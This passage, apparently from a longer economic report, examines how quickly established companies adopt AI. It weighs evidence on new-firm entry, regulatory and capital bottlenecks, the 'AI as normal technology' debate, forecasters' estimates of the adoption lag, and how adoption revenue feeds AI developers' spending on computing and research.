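The number of new businesses is weak evidence that AI has made it cheaper to start one. Applications to start a business in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023, but most of the increase came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Established companies can buy the same AI at the same price, so a new company has a lasting cost advantage only if its organisation lets it get more out of the AI.

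People who think small teams can now compete with large companies often cite revenue per employee. The figures vary greatly in quality.

| Company | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee | Basis for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2013 | $10.2 million | 55 | $185,000 | Audited accounts |
| Lemonade, 2024 | $527 million | About 1,200 | $430,000 | Audited accounts |
| Lovable, July 2025 | $100 million a year | 45 | $2.2 million | Company's claim |

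Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software from written instructions, reported annual recurring revenue, which usually means the latest month's subscriptions multiplied by twelve. It said it reached this level in eight months. If monthly revenue rose steadily from zero, the company would have taken in about $33 million over those eight months. Lovable also pays other companies for the AI models it uses. If half its revenue went to them, the rest would come to $1.1 million per employee, which is still a lot.

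A company can have high revenue per employee without AI doing the work. Nvidia's audited revenue for its 2025 financial year was about $3.6 million for each of its 36,000 employees, partly because other companies manufacture its chips. A few dozen people can also disrupt an industry without generative AI, as WhatsApp did. When Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014, WhatsApp had about 450 million users and had taken a lot of business from mobile operators' text messages. Its success shows how little it costs to copy software.

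### How fast new companies replace old ones

American retailing is the best-known case of productivity growing because new businesses replaced old ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, followed individual shops through the government's retail censuses from 1987 to 1997. Almost all the growth in output per hour came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Shops that stayed open contributed very little, even though they could have bought the same scanners and computers. The three economists had earlier found much the same in car repair.

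Ten years is a long time compared with the shortest estimates of the lag, and many of the new shops belonged to companies that were already well established. Foster and colleagues found that new shops belonging to large national chains, which replaced single independent shops, played a disproportionate role. Walmart, the largest chain, had opened its first store in 1962, 25 years before the period began. Replacement also matters less in some industries. In manufacturing, where a new competitor needs a factory, the same economists attributed only about a quarter of productivity growth over ten years to plants opening and closing.

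Fast replacement also doesn't continue forever. Artz and colleagues note in *Churning in Rural and Urban Retail Markets* that retailing was one of the first American industries in which firm openings and closings declined. A forecast based on the 1990s may therefore be too optimistic about new companies today. Online shopping has spread even more slowly. Amazon began selling books in 1995, and in 2024 online sales made up about 16% of American retail sales.

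The time a new company needs depends on how fast it grows. If its market share starts at *s*₀ and doubles every *d* years, it reaches a share *s* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*s* / *s*₀)

The table starts from a share of 0.1% and uses 5% as a guess for when established companies take the threat seriously.

| Time to double | Time to reach 5% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 27 months |
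| 1 year | 5.6 years | 9 years |
| 2 years | 11 years | 18 years |

Real companies would probably take longer, because growth slows as they run out of customers who are easy to win. But several new companies can grow at once, so the share can also refer to all of them combined.

Lemonade, an American insurer founded in 2015, comes close to a test of the argument in insurance. It built its business around software and lets AI settle simple claims without a human adjuster. At the end of 2024, its customers were paying premiums of about $944 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the American property and casualty insurance market. Premiums had doubled about every two years since 2020, partly through an acquisition. At that pace, Lemonade would reach 5% of the market in the mid-2030s. It also lost $202 million in 2024. Lemonade was built with weaker AI than a company founded in 2026 would have, but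 its history suggests that modern processes alone are not enough to gain a large share of an insurance market quickly.

New entrants would therefore hardly affect the insurer in the earlier examples, which redesigned its claims work in September 2030, 18 months after AI could handle claims. A competitor that started with 0.1% of the market when AI became capable, and doubled every year, would have had less than 0.3% by then. New entrants would matter more if established insurers would otherwise take fifteen years to redesign their work, because the new companies would have time to grow.

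The retail evidence also suggests that an established company could move faster by opening a new unit built around AI and letting it take over from the old one, as retail chains did with new stores. An insurer could set up a subsidiary with its own claims process, sell new policies through it and let the old operation shrink as existing policies end. The subsidiary could use the parent's money, records and reputation without inheriting its layers of approval. Managers of the old operation might still resist, since the subsidiary would take their customers.

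### Software companies, banks and hospitals

How much entry can shorten the lag depends on what a newcomer needs besides AI. The table compares typical cases.

| Requirement | Software company | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Usually none | Banking licence | Approval for the site, licensed staff |
| Capital | Little | Rises with lending | Large, before the first patient |
| Physical assets | Rented computing | Few | Wards, operating theatres, scanners |
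| Trust | A free trial may be enough | Deposit insurance helps | Reputation and doctors' referrals |
| Contracts | A month to several years | Most customers can leave | Agreements with health insurers |
| Data | Much of it public | Credit and payment histories | Patient records held elsewhere |

A software company can put a product on sale within weeks, and a dissatisfied customer on a monthly subscription can switch to it almost at once. Doubling in size every three months is rare but possible, so new companies could force change within two or three years. Selling to large companies is slower, because many have long contracts with their current suppliers and they run the legal and security checks that Amodei described. A customer with four years left on a contract may wait even if the new product is better and cheaper.

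In the EU, a new bank needs at least €5 million of initial capital, and the authorities have up to 12 months to decide on its application. Preparing an acceptable application can take longer. The financial company Revolut applied for a British banking licence in 2021 and received one, with restrictions, in July 2024. Meanwhile it attracted millions of British customers under a less demanding licence for electronic money. A newcomer can therefore change how people make payments years before it can compete fully for their deposits and loans.

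Growth takes capital too. Suppose the German bank with 40 loan officers has €1 billion in consumer loans. Under the EU's standard method, such loans usually count at 75% of their value, and the bank needs capital of about 10.5% of the result:

€1 billion × 0.75 × 0.105 ≈ €79 million

A new bank with the same loans would need about as much capital, however few people it employed. If investors wanted a 10% return, that capital would cost it €7.9 million a year. Forty officers at €70,000 each cost €2.8 million. AI could therefore remove nearly all of the officers' cost, but the bank would still have to pay the larger cost of the capital.

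Missing data can make early customers expensive for a new lender or insurer. An insurer with thirty years of claims knows which houses flood, while a newcomer has to guess and tends to attract the customers it has underpriced. Laws can reduce this disadvantage. EU rules already require banks to share a customer's payment-account data with other licensed firms if the customer agrees.

A hospital is the hardest of the three to replace. Construction takes years, and many American states require a certificate of need for certain new health facilities, which gives existing hospitals a chance to object. AI does little to speed up construction or approval. Nurses still have to treat patients in person, and licensing rules keep doctors responsible for many decisions. Petersson guessed that AI was two years from being able to run a company like Walmart and five years from being able to do the same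 in health care, but even if he is right, a new hospital might not have opened by then.

New companies can still take over parts of a hospital's work that don't require a building. A prescription-renewal service like the one in Utah's trial could spread to other states much faster than anyone could build wards. The hospital would lose some of its simplest work, but its surgery and emergency care would stay largely the same.

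## Estimates of the lag, from about a year to several decades

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an established company needs 6 months to buy an AI system, 24 months to redesign its work and 12 months for legal steps, such as consulting employees and getting a regulator's approval. The table shows how many months the whole change takes, depending on how much AI speeds up purchasing and redesign and on whether the legal steps can run at the same time.

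| Purchasing and redesign | Legal steps come last | Legal steps run alongside |
|---|---|---|
| At normal speed | 42 | 30 |
| Four times faster | 19.5 | 12 |
| Instantaneous | 12 | 12 |

Purchasing and redesign take up 30 of the original 42 months. By Amdahl's law, making them four times faster makes the whole change only about twice as fast:

1 / (12/42 + (30/42)/4) ≈ 2.15

Even if AI completed purchasing and redesign instantly, the company would still need 12 months for the legal steps. Running the legal steps in parallel with the other work saves time, but the total then depends on whichever takes longer. Once purchasing and redesign are 2.5 times faster, they also take 12 months, so using AI to speed them up further saves no more time.

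An estimate of the lag therefore depends mostly on which steps AI cannot speed up, how long they take and how often a company has to repeat them. People who expect decades think there are many such steps and that companies repeat them often, while those who expect a year or two think there are few, or that very capable AI could shorten even legal steps.

### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for a lag of decades in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the claim that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Building products, adopting them and spreading them through the economy are each limited in speed, so faster research doesn't automatically change businesses faster.

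Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that new methods spread very slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research, they had listed about 50 ways organisations make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods with a small number of hand-picked factors. None used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. They think safety is a major reason, because nobody can test how a complex model will behave in every situation.

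Their main example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

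This evidence is weaker than it looks. Organisations might keep using simple models because complex ones predict human behaviour no better, which would not be a lag. Hospitals adopted the sepsis tool, so although it shows why they should be cautious, it is a poor example of caution slowing adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, except in dangerous uses, to spread only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, as electricity did in factories. They say generative AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers, if measured by how much people used each. A popular comparison suggests it spread faster, because 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers within three. But that comparison leaves out how many hours people spent using either, and a personal computer cost far more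 than a chatbot account.

Developers also have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, an AI system from Google DeepMind, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, since better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, which improved them further. But the process took over two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand in each round.

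Such rounds can turn months into years. Suppose a regulator lets AI settle 1% of an insurer's claims for a year, then doubles the share each year as long as few customers are harmed. AI would take seven years to reach all the claims. If AI improved enough for the regulator to allow tenfold increases, this would take two years, but the regulator would still need a year each time to see what went wrong. The company in the opening calculation goes through its legal steps only once, which is one reason its total is so short.

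Narayanan and Kapoor say that these limits lie outside the AI, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, relays the same view about business software, that rethinking its purpose will take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI progresses. Coding agents can already replace software quickly, as the translation of Bun showed, but deciding what the new software should do takes longer.

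Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will automate much of the economy all at once. When a task becomes automated, its price falls and people move to other work, so the tasks worth automating keep changing. Each sector would have its own lag, and an average might not match any of them.

### Replies to the argument

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasting group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a budget, technicians and training sessions, while a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without any of these.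 The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor later argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures measure how many people use AI, but not what they use it for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

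The 76% and the 12% are hard to reconcile, and both were old by late 2026. Even the higher figure is weak evidence of change in organisational practice, because a doctor can check a treatment plan with ChatGPT while the hospital keeps the same departments, approvals and records. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are more relevant to how long redesign takes, because they concern how deeply people use AI.

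The most aggressive user of a technology also doesn't always determine how fast others adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, became the market leader. Cruise expanded faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and its owner decided to shut it down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies in one heavily watched industry don't settle the question, but they show that a reckless pioneer can fail before its competitors have to copy it.

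The AI Futures Project has a better answer to the point about learning from use, which is that developers could improve products in fewer rounds if automated research produced AI that learned from fewer examples. Self-driving cars took two decades partly because AI needs far more examples than a person does. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours.

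That would help less with the insurer's seven years, since the regulator spends them waiting for rare mistakes to come to light. Regulators let teenagers drive after a short test partly because they know from long experience what kinds of mistakes new drivers make, but they have no such experience with a new AI system, however quickly it learned.

The AI Futures Project also expects AI laboratories to adopt AI almost immediately, because they are lightly regulated and understand the technology. Once they have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, including by persuading governments to cut bureaucracy. That would also shorten the 12 months of legal steps in the opening calculation. But there is no evidence of how governments would respond to such an AI, because none exists yet. The group accepts that building robots and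 refitting factories would be harder.

Two shorter replies challenge the reasoning itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore keep behaving like earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nobody can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an "ivory tower", away from the real world, and much of the dispute depends on whether that is true.

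### Where the two sides agree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything they can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the new procedures it needs. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

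They disagree about whether that will happen. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their April dates. They expected progress to speed up sharply once AI fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through use in the real world, which would limit its pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

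Much of the dispute about the lag is therefore about the capability gap. If automated research soon produces AI that can do everything, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework fails. If it produces AI that is excellent at research but unreliable elsewhere, even *AI 2027* predicts that companies will change gradually. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities matters more here than any evidence on how slowly companies adopt technology.

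The agreement also means that events in the next few years will not easily show which view is right. Both sides thought that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, and that AI might still fail at tasks as simple as booking a flight. In a May 2026 post, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market because American unemployment was below 5% and growth was ordinary. *AI 2027* would have predicted the same conditions for 2026.

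Progress in AI research itself is a better test. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI began to improve itself, but wrote that the field was "nowhere near" that point. That claim became much harder to defend a year later, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

Their guide also makes clear that "decades" is not a measured period. People change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas nobody can predict when an institution will reform. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They add that AI often speeds up the part of a job that earlier software had already made fast, and leaves the bottleneck unchanged. If so, the opening calculation is too generous, because the steps that AI speeds up may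 take little of the total time.

### Estimates of one to five years

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei estimated the lag at one or two years from the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work a person does through a screen. He was about 90% confident that it would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, with about 50% confidence, that it would take only one to three.

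He was less sure how long AI companies would then take to earn trillions of dollars in revenue. He thought it could take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. In the slowest case he found plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

The estimate depends on how fast sales can grow. Amodei thought such AI might be attractive enough for revenue to grow three- to tenfold a year even from hundreds of billions of dollars, which he said no company had ever done. Growing from $300 billion to $3 trillion would take about two years at threefold growth and one year at tenfold. At 50% a year, still very fast for a large company, it would take almost six years.

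He made exceptions for some industries. Robotics might need another year or two. AI might invent cures long before everyone receives them, just as polio still exists decades after the invention of a vaccine. He said the Covid-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, despite the urgency. He also worried that places with close ties to Silicon Valley might see economic growth of 50% a year while growth elsewhere hardly changed.

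AI revenue could reach the trillions with or without much reorganisation of companies, depending on how much AI costs relative to the labour it replaces. If it cost the same, $2 trillion of revenue would mean replacing labour worth about 4% of the $50 trillion that Patel says companies pay in wages. If it cost a tenth as much, the share would be about 40%. Replacing 4% might leave most companies organised much as before, but replacing 40% could hardly do so.

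Patel expects an even shorter adoption lag than Amodei does, a "slight slowdown," but he gave no number of years. He said that if established companies refused to use a country of geniuses, the geniuses would start their own companies. Those companies would still need time to win customers.

Patel expects the whole process to take longer than this suggests, because he thinks AI still lacks abilities that employees have. He told Amodei that Anthropic's cautious spending would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied that this was not his view. They therefore disagree mainly about when sufficiently capable AI will exist, and much less about how long companies will take to use it.

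### How much depends on the end date

The table puts these estimates side by side. None of them starts at exactly the point when AI does most AI research.

| Forecaster | Start | End | Time between them | Main obstacles assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses", probably 2027 to 2029 | AI revenue in the trillions, probably before 2030 | One or two years, five at a stretch | Purchasing, security checks, persuading managers, drug approval |
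| Patel | AI that learns on the job, no date given | AI in general use at work | Slight delay | Missing abilities |
| AI Futures Project | Self-improvement loop, 2027 to 2035 | Strong AGI, median dates of 2030 to 2035 | No figure for ordinary companies | Robots and factories |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date given | Transformative effects on the economy | Decades | Safety, learning from use, slow organisations, law |

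The AI Futures Project's dates are for AI capabilities and don't cover when an insurer, for example, would redesign its claims work, although the group expects rapid change once strong AGI exists. In 2025, it estimated that the self-improvement loop would start in two to ten years.

To see how much the choice of dates matters, suppose that history goes as follows. The dates are invented.

| Event | Date |
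|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | March 2028 |
| AI matches the best experts at almost all computer work | March 2029 |
| AI companies earn $2 trillion a year | March 2031 |
| Half of large companies have redesigned their work | March 2036 |
| National statistics show a large gain in productivity | March 2043 |

Amodei's start and end points give a lag of two years. Counting from automated research gives eight years to the redesign and 15 to the productivity gain. Amodei and Narayanan could both claim that this history proved them right. The choice of end date accounts for 12 of the 13 years between the shortest and longest figures, and the choice of start date accounts for the other one.

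Forecasters would still have some disagreements if they chose the same dates. In this history, half of large companies have redesigned their work seven years after AI becomes able to do almost any computer work. The AI Futures Project would probably find that far too slow, because it expects such AI to help remove the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor might find it too fast, at least in dangerous industries, and they doubt that such AI will exist by 2029. Forecasters could best test their views against each other by predicting the redesign date directly for each industry.

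The start date could also change for political reasons. Rodriguez and Cox describe the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of very fast economic growth. Companies would then have years to reorganise around the AI they already had. Many might finish before AI had fully taken over AI research, so the lag could be short or even negative.

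### What AI developers stake on the answer

AI developers have to act on an estimate of the lag, because they order computing power long before they know how much customers will buy. Amodei gave Anthropic as an example. The company began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Since a data centre takes a year or two to build, it had to decide almost at once how much computing power it wanted for the end of 2027.

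| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion |
| Tenfold each year, but one year late | $100 billion |

If Anthropic had trusted the tenfold trend, it might have ordered computing worth $1 trillion a year for five years. Amodei said that the company would then go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, and that no hedge could prevent it. So he chose to buy less and accepted the risk of turning customers away.

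He may have exaggerated slightly, since a company with too much computing capacity could rent some of it to others. But if AI spread slowly everywhere, Anthropic's competitors would also have too much, and rental prices would fall just when Anthropic needed to rent out its own.

Demand in 2026 stayed close to the path of tenfold annual growth that Amodei thought too risky to bet on. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue grew by 47% in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third, it would reach an annual rate of about $100 billion, ten times the level at the start of 2026. Another year of 47% quarterly growth would bring that rate to roughly $470 billion, less than half of the $1 trillion on the tenfold path, and a company that had bet on that path would go bankrupt.

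Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are still a large bet on adoption. If it paid this sum evenly over five years, the period in Amodei's example, it would pay $179 billion a year, or 2.6 times its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The actual period may be longer or shorter. Anthropic can afford this if its revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent pace, but not if most companies do no more than give their staff AI tools.

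The industry as a whole has also bet on fast adoption. Amodei estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Developers could stop expanding if sales were disappointing. If they kept expanding and revenue didn't reach the trillions until 2033 instead of 2029, they would have to find several trillion dollars elsewhere.

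### How slow adoption could slow AI research

Sales to ordinary companies also help pay for AI research. Amodei described a simplified AI company that buys $100 billion of computing a year and plans to use half for customers and half for research. The half that serves customers earns $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The other two rows in the table apply the same ratio to weaker and stronger demand, in billions of dollars.

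| Demand | Computing for customers | Revenue | Computing for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 90 | 70 | −10 |
| As planned | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

Weak demand helps research at first, because researchers can run experiments on the computing that customers don't want. But it leaves the company with less revenue to buy computing for the next year. If the company spends all of its revenue on new computing and gives half of that computing to research, research gets $45 billion worth after weak demand, $75 billion worth after demand as planned, and $105 billion worth after strong demand. Slow adoption can therefore speed up AI research for a year and then slow it down.

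Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses should put more of its computing into research anyway, since better AI would repay the cost. Amodei answered that returns diminish. Raising the share for research from 50% to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large, and the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also pointed out that a company that sold nothing could not raise money or sign contracts for the following year's computing.

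Investors can cover the difference for a while, and they have reason to if they expect large profits later, but their returns also depend on adoption. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI adoption across the economy is one of the main ways developers will eventually justify their spending. It adds that people who expect rapid change too easily dismiss court cases, compliance and old computer systems by appealing to competitive pressure.

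Cunningham and colleagues include this connection in their model. Once AI companies can spend revenue on further development, two more loops add to the one between algorithms and capabilities, and progress sustains itself if

*K* + *T* + *E* > 1

Here *K* is the strength of the original loop. *T* is the strength of the loop in which revenue from more capable AI pays for computing power and data for training. *E* is the strength of the loop in which that revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. If better AI brought in no extra revenue, *T* and *E* would both be zero.

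At the estimated 9% per point of capability, *K* is about 0.6, so the loops through revenue would have to add about 0.4 for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues didn't calculate *T* or *E*, and there is hardly any data for doing so. They expect these loops to be slower than the original one, since a company has to sell its products and build data centres before the money helps research. But they consider it self-evident that revenue already helps research this way within individual AI companies, even without large effects on the wider economy.

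This connection complicates any forecast that treats the start and end of the lag as independent. Suppose established companies take longer than expected to redesign their work, and AI developers can afford less research as a result. AI might then take over most AI research in 2030 instead of 2028. If companies still finished their redesign in 2036, the measured lag would fall from eight years to six, even though slow adoption had delayed the automation of research.

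Expectations can have a similar effect before anyone knows how fast companies will change. A developer that expects to wait five years for large revenues will order less computing than one that expects to wait one year. It will then have less computing for research when the data centres open, even if customers come sooner than it expected.
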